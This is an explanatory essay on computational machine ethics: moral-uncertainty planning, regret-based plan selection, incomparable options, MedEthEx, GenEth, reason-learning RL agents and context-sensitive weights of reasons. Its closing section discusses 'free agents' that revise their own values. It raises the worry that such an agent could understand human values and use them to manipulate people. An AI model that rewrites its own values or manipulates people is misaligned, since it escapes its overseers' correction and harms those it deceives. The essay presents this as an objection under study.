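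The patient wins because the adjustment shifts credence towards the theory that happens to use higher numbers. It could be reasonable to overrule two theories because they rely on the same shaky forecast, but doubt about the forecast does not lower the total for the insulin at all. Both theories' scores for the insulin get a reliability factor of 0.1, and rescaling the credences cancels it. If the theory with rules scored the options 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, the insulin would win by 1 to 0, although the theory's preference would be just as strong. The method therefore requires theories to agree on what a score of zero means, as well as on units.

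### Judging a plan by what one would regret

Another approach, hypothetical retrospection, avoids adding up scores from different theories. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson recommends imagining each way a decision could turn out and asking whether, looking back, it was wrong given what one knew at the time. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) applied this to single actions, partly because Hansson doubts that one number can capture how good an outcome is. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends it to whole plans.

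Suppose a company can make beauty products or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has no reason for regret, because it took a good risk. If it makes beauty products, it can regret missing the chance to save lives.

The planner looks at every possible outcome of each plan. A theory counts as a ground for regret if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

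- Could another plan have led to a better outcome, according to this theory?
- Was that other plan also better in expectation, according to this theory?

A plan's non-acceptability is the probability that a theory gives ground for regret, added up over the theories. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total. (The paper's printed formula instead counts every opposing argument, so dividing the same outcomes more finely could change the total.)

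Its main example is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. A new supply arrives in two hours. Each hour without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. One theory counts each death as −10, and another forbids stealing. If neither theory has priority, the rule gives these results.

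| Plan | Expected utility | Regret over deaths | Regret over stealing | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −8.4 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal now | −5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | −8 | 0.76 | 0.4 | 1.16 |

Stealing now gives Hal no reason to regret any deaths, even if both people die, because it offers the best prospect of preventing deaths. But it always breaks the ban on stealing, so Hal should wait. Designers can also rank the theories. If preventing deaths comes first, the ban no longer counts against stealing now, and Hal should steal.

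Kolker and colleagues also tested the planner on a longer version of the problem. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. Hal may be arrested on the way and can leave money for Carla. The theories now treat Hal's and Carla's interests separately.

| Theories | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's interests, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
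| Carla's interests first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's interests first | Steal | 0 |
| Both interests and a ban on stealing, equal rank | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both interests and a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave a large payment | 0.147 |

The 0.109 matches the chance that Hal steals the insulin and Carla then dies. Hal has a 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128 chance of surviving two steps and avoiding arrest, and Carla then has about an 85% chance of dying before the delivery, which together give about 0.109. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the figure comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway, but the second question rules this out, because no plan was better for Hal in expectation.

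Adding the ban raises the total by exactly 0.128, so the ban seems to count only in outcomes where Hal lives long enough to steal. This explains why stealing wins here but lost in the simple version, where Hal could steal at once. It also means that a plan to steal looks less objectionable when the thief is more likely to die before carrying it out.

The method needs no exchange rate between theories because it ignores how bad each outcome is. A 10% chance of regretting a death counts for less than an 11% chance of regretting a scratched car, if the regrets come from different theories of equal rank. The planner solved each version of the insulin problem in under a tenth of a second, but the number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of a plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend it only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

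### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

All these methods assume that each theory can rank every pair of options, or at least every pair of outcomes. Laitinen and Sahlgren discuss cases where this seems to fail in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must either join the French Resistance or stay with his ailing mother. Neither choice seems better, but they do not seem equally good either, because a small improvement to one, such as a slightly safer posting in the Resistance, would not make it the better choice.

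The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options are comparable. Nobody can say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a terrible composer, so sculptors and composers can be compared. Chang says that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that comparison is possible, but point out that parity would be hard to program. A slightly more creative Michelangelo would still be on a par with Mozart, as the actual Michelangelo is, yet he would be more creative than the actual Michelangelo. If equal numbers mean parity, a single number for each artist cannot represent this.

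Keeping separate scores can reproduce the pattern. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes this standard response to Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. The agent keeps every option that no other option beats on all counts, without weighting the values. In the earlier example, option A scored 0 for injury and 6 for deception, while option B scored 1 for each, so neither beats the other on both counts. Reducing A's deception to 5 makes it better than the original A, but still not better than B. The agent can discard the original A, but it still has to choose between the improved A and B.

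Chang thinks a person can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which creates a new reason to favour it. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that this helps a robot, which has no authority to create reasons the way a person does by making a promise. A designer could program the robot always to prefer B to A, but the same problem could arise between B and a slightly better A.

The robot could stop and phone its user, which keeps the decision with a person but limits the robot's independence. Laitinen and Sahlgren also suggest that it could treat all the remaining options as good enough and flip a coin. This works for a single choice, but repeated coin flips can do harm. A robot that can revise its choice might move from the improved A to B, and then from B to the original A, which is worse than the option it started with. To prevent this, it would have to remember which options it had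 already given up.

### What learned rankings hide

An agent that learns from people's choices may never find out that two options were incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. The person may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that the usual way of collecting preferences makes the problem worse, because people must choose one option and cannot say that the two are incomparable. The paper proposes allowing that answer and giving the AI several separate payoffs instead of one.

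When experts in the survey for the Relative Ethical Violation model answered "neither", they could have meant that the actions were equally bad or that they could not be compared. Adding another answer option to the survey would help but would not be enough.

Researchers could tell the difference by slightly improving one option and asking again. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, 99% prefer an improved A to the original, and people still split evenly between B and the improved A. A common type of reward model gives each option one number and predicts choices from the difference between the numbers. If it fits the first two results, it must predict that 99% will prefer the improved A to B. This error would reveal the gap, but only if researchers had collected all three comparisons.

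## Agents that learn duties and reasons from cases

An agent can also learn the moral standard itself from people's comparisons between actions. Designers who use moral rewards decide in advance what the rewards measure, and the agent learns conduct that earns them. Other programs start from cases that people have judged and look for a standard that fits the judgments. The Metric of Evil's designers similarly fitted weights to experts' verdicts, but they had already decided how to combine the harms, which these programs also learn.

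### A principle from four medical cases

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, which advises health workers on one kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker can either try again to persuade the patient or accept the refusal.

The three relevant duties are to prevent harm, to benefit the patient, and to respect the patient's autonomy. An expert scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from +2 to −2. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if it rests on something like a false belief or depression.

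Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. Trying again to persuade the patient scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for benefit and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. According to the project's ethicist, accepting is correct because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body.

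The program learned from this case and three others. The numbers below are the score for accepting minus the score for trying again.

| Refusal | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| Drug that eases a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, by a patient who wrongly believes he is free of cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
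| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, by a depressed patient | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover every correct example and no incorrect one. Swapping the two actions in each case supplies the incorrect examples. It learned that action A is preferable to action B if at least one of these conditions holds:

- A scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy.
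- A scores at most 1 point lower on harm, 3 lower on benefit and 1 lower on autonomy.
- A scores at least 1 point higher on harm and at most 2 lower on autonomy.
- A scores at least 3 points higher on benefit and at most 2 lower on autonomy.

Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic meets the top condition. For this dilemma, the four conditions amount to a simple principle: try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The principle settles all 18 cases that the scores allow, but nine of them are easy because the patient's decision is fully autonomous and the answer is then always to accept.

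Anderson and colleagues argue that a weighted sum could not express such a principle, and two of their own cases confirm this. Let $h$, $b$ and $a$ be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires $4h+4b<3a$, and the chemotherapy case requires $2h+2b>2a$, which means $4h+4b>4a$. No positive weights satisfy both inequalities.

The result depends on the scores, though, which only rank levels of satisfaction. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would reproduce all 18 verdicts. The cases therefore rule out a weighted sum of these particular scores, but not weighted sums in general.

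### Letting experts add what matters

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extends the method to other kinds of dilemma. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter in it, and says which of two actions is preferable. The program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature, rather than starting with a list of duties.

In one example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. In the ethicist's first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not intervene. The relevant features are preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. A later case, in which the driver is speeding to a hospital, adds the speed limit and imminent harm to people as features.

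The program also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, and the ethicist stands by both verdicts, the cases must differ in some way the scores don't capture, so the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. This is an advantage over fitting weights to a fixed list of considerations, where a missing one would only show up as a poor fit.

After six driving cases, GenEth had learned a principle with five conditions, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable. Three are simple: the action does better at staying in lane, at preventing a collision, or at preventing imminent harm to people.

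These conditions can conflict. Suppose the car can avoid hitting a pedestrian only by leaving its lane. Swerving is preferable under one condition because it prevents harm, and not swerving is preferable under another because it keeps the car in its lane. If a program treats this as a tie, its ranking becomes inconsistent, because swerving in time is better than swerving too late to prevent all the harm, yet each would tie with staying in lane and hitting the pedestrian at full speed. An ethicist could correct this by entering the case, and Anderson and Anderson expect that additional cases will refine the principle, but someone has to think of the case before the car encounters it.

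Five ethicists tested GenEth by answering 28 questions from four areas, including driving and search and rescue. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and the majority agreed with it on every question. The project's own ethicist was one of the five and agreed every time, while the other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers (85%). About 60% of the questions repeated cases from training, so the figures are better evidence of whether other ethicists share the original judgments than of how the principles handle new cases.

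Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit criticise GenEth in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. They object that it usually sorts actions into only five levels for each feature, and that it cannot learn from inconsistent judgments until someone removes the inconsistencies. They also call it "flat" because it treats every relevant fact as the same kind of thing. A promise is a reason to do something, for example, while being released from the promise only cancels that reason. They grant that GenEth has the advantage of producing principles in a logical language. A user can trace a verdict to the condition that decided it, and from there to the cases behind that condition.

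Anderson and colleagues reject utilitarianism because it conflicts with most ethicists' intuitions, for instance by permitting the killing of one person to save five. A utilitarian would make the more basic objection that those intuitions are sometimes wrong, and that a program that learns from them will learn the errors too.

### An agent that learns reasons

MedEthEx advises a person, who decides what to do. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 thesis by Lisa Dargasz, builds a learned standard into an agent that acts. The agent has to carry a package over a narrow bridge across a river. People walking nearby may fall into the water and drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent bumps into someone on the bridge, it may push them in.

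At first the agent knows no moral reasons, so it delivers the package and ignores a drowning person. A moral judge then tells it which duty it neglected (to rescue) and which fact was the reason for that duty (someone is in the water). The agent stores this connection as a rule and ranks the new reason above the ones it was acting on. Through such corrections it builds a theory of which facts are reasons for which duties, and which reasons outweigh others.

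The theory restricts the agent's trained behaviour in two ways, depending on the duty.

- **Rescuing people** is a goal. When this duty applies, a separately trained rescue policy takes over from the delivery policy.
- **Not pushing people off the bridge** is a constraint. A neural network predicts which move would push someone, a shield blocks that move, and the delivery policy chooses among the rest.

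The duties conflict when no available move satisfies both, as when someone on the bridge stands between the agent and a drowning person. If the agent has not learned which reason is stronger, it picks one at random. If the judge corrects that choice, the agent gives the other duty priority whenever the two conflict again.

The order of the reasons settles conflicts between them, so designers do not need to work out how many points a rescue is worth compared with a push or a delivery. They can give the rescue policy 1 point for a rescue. This avoids much of the difficulty of designing ethical rewards.

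In the experiments, the judge taught the agent both reasons and the priority of rescue. The agent learned to reason accordingly, and its behaviour conformed to the duties it derived. However, the judge was a program with a fixed set of rules, so the result shows that the agent can recover rules somebody has already written down. Human judges, who may hesitate or disagree, would be a harder test. The prototype's shield also assumes that at most one move at a time could push someone.

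The ranking is also crude, because the agent registers that someone is on the bridge but not how many people are there. After one correction, it will therefore risk pushing several people into the water to rescue one. Dargasz suggests that pushing someone in to rescue someone else is arguably justifiable, but many philosophers would object to endangering one person to save another.

Alcaraz and colleagues identify another weakness in the agent's logic. It ranks reasons but doesn't weight them, so it has no natural way to let several weaker reasons together outweigh a stronger one.

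A judge whose priorities depend on the circumstances would be a bigger problem for the agent. If the judge ranked rescue above not pushing in one conflict and below it in another, the agent's update rule would rank each reason above the other. GenEth's method for resolving contradictions would help, because the judge could point out a fact that distinguishes the two situations, such as a second rescuer nearby, and the agent could learn a separate rule for cases where that fact holds.

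### When a reward counts as moral

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a trained agent's behaviour can justifiably be called moral only if the agent has a reward function for morality, separate from the one for its own task. A policy is then moral if it maximises the moral reward, and an action is moral if it belongs to such a policy. They apply this test to three reinforcement learning designs.

In 2016, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman used an earlier version of the choice between cakes and killings that HERA's designers used. The agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but it can ask. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The best policy is to ask and then act on the answer.

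This design passes the test because it has a "true" ethical reward. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the agent follows the moral policy only because that policy has the highest expected reward. They also find the underlying moral theory very odd, because it implies that killing the three people could be the right thing to do. If wrong actions earn nothing, asking carries no penalty and both possibilities are equally likely, asking first is worth 2 points on average, killing without asking 1.5, and baking without asking 0.5. Under these assumptions, an agent that could not ask would kill. The test can therefore be used to identify which reward is supposed to be the moral one, but not to judge whether that reward is any good.

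Noothigattu and colleagues designed another Pac-Man agent that is meant to avoid eating ghosts. It infers a reward from demonstrations of good play and trains one policy on that reward and another on the game's points. A third component chooses between the two policies at each moment. The inferred reward penalises eating ghosts but also rewards playing the game well. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that neither policy is based on a purely moral standard, and that there is therefore no principled basis for calling Pac-Man's behaviour moral.

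A low total could mean that Pac-Man ate a ghost or just that it played badly, so a designer could not use the total to compare how wrong two actions are. This matters for a detriment measure, though it may not matter to someone who only wants the ghosts left alone.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' recent work fares best. It gives each value its own reward, so an action can be good in one respect and bad in another. One of Knoks and Slavkovik's two complaints is that the design treats the agent's own objective as a moral value and allows it anywhere in the ranking except at the top. An agent that ranks its objective above some other value will sometimes act immorally to achieve it. Ranking the objective last would fix this.

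The other complaint is that the order of the values is fixed, so welfare cannot rank above a promise in the case of the drowning child and below one in other cases.

### Fixed weights that respond to context

The objection is stronger against fixed orders than against fixed weights. A weighted sum can let a child's life outweigh a dinner date and a solemn promise outweigh a small pleasure, because the amounts at stake differ. The weighted sum fails when the same reason, in the same amount, counts for more in one context than in another.

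The best reply to this is in work that Alcaraz, Knoks and a third colleague published two years before the assessment. They give each reason a fixed default weight, then add facts that change how much the reason counts. An amplifier increases a reason's weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter cancels it. An action is permissible if no other option has a higher total weight.

In their example, your mother gave you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece would like it, but earlier today she stole a toy from another child. Your only options are to eat the cake or give it to her. Your mother, who is on a video call, then sees that your niece is hungry and releases you from the promise. You also know that your niece sincerely regrets the theft.

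| Reason | Default weight | After the release and the regret |
|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat it (for eating) | 2 | 0 |
| You would enjoy it (for eating) | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry (for giving) | 3 | 3 |
| She would enjoy it (for giving) | 2 | 2 |
| She stole a toy (against giving) | 3 | 1 |
| **Total for eating** | **4** | **2** |
| **Total for giving** | **2** | **4** |

With the default weights, you should eat the cake. The release cancels the promise and the regret reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, so you should give the cake away. Either change alone would produce a tie. The context changes the verdict, but the default weights stay the same.

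A genetic algorithm can learn the default weights from cases, but experts first have to say which facts are reasons or modifiers and what each one affects. The algorithm starts with ten sets of weights. Over 100 rounds, it keeps the sets that reproduce the most verdicts and mixes and randomly alters others.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested this on artificial cases, using 200 for training and 300 for testing. With 50 relevant facts, the learned weights gave the right verdict in 90% to 95% of the test cases, depending on the formula for combining weights. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when they replaced the verdicts in about 40% of the training cases with random ones. When every fact had the same weight, accuracy was 62% to 73%. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which facts bear on which options, and learning the weights adds 22 to 28 percentage points.

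A computer generated all the cases and verdicts from the same kind of model that the algorithm was trying to fit. The tests show that the algorithm can recover hidden weights if morality has this structure, but they don't show that morality has it. Some philosophers deny that it does, because they think a fact can count in favour of an action in one context and against it in another. Pleasure, for example, usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure does not. The model could represent this by cancelling the usual reason and adding a new one against the act, but the designer would have to anticipate the exception. If the experts forgot that people can be released from promises, for example, the robot would go on eating the cake after being released.

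### Agents that revise their own values

In all these systems, people supply the relevant considerations or the corrections. Advocates of "free agents" want the agent to work out for itself what matters. Its designer chooses only an initial evaluation, which gives each state of the world a value, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher values. The agent also learns to reason by storing, comparing and manipulating information. Its reasoning can change the evaluation as well as its plans, much as studying ethics may change what a philosopher values and does.

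In a rough version, someone might tell a language model which mathematical objective it was trained on and ask what objective would make its answers more moral. They would then train a new model on the suggested objective and could ask that model the same question.

The main argument for this approach is that a fixed measure preserves its designers' mistakes. An agent built 500 years ago to enforce the values of its time might have helped hunt witches, whereas one that could question those values might have objected. Advocates also expect free agents to be harder to misuse, because a network of beliefs that support one another would be harder to replace than a list of rules.

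The most serious objection is that it is unclear what evidence should guide the revisions. Suppose the agent finds that two societies disagree about whether children must obey their parents. If moral truths are the same everywhere, at least one society is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If morality depends on culture, each society's view is good evidence about what is right there. The agent therefore has to know whether morality depends on culture before it can learn from what it observes. It could assign a probability to each possibility, but it would then need evidence to decide between them, and philosophers have looked for such evidence for thousands of years without settling the question. The basic design can't represent this kind of doubt, because it holds only one evaluation at a time.

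Defenders reply that some moral claims, such as that less pain for everyone is better than more, may hold in every culture, while others may depend on where one lives. They propose starting agents with different values in different environments and seeing whether their conclusions converge. Agreement among agents with very different origins would be interesting, but agents that had all learned from human writing might agree only because they had learned from the same texts.

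Convergence is also far from certain. A person with no concern for others can understand their values very well and use that knowledge to manipulate them. An agent with a bad initial evaluation might do the same, in which case better reasoning would make it more dangerous without making it more moral.

Defenders accept that a free agent might have to rely on human intuitions because they are the most reliable available. It would then depend on people's judgments about cases, as MedEthEx does, but it would decide for itself which to trust.
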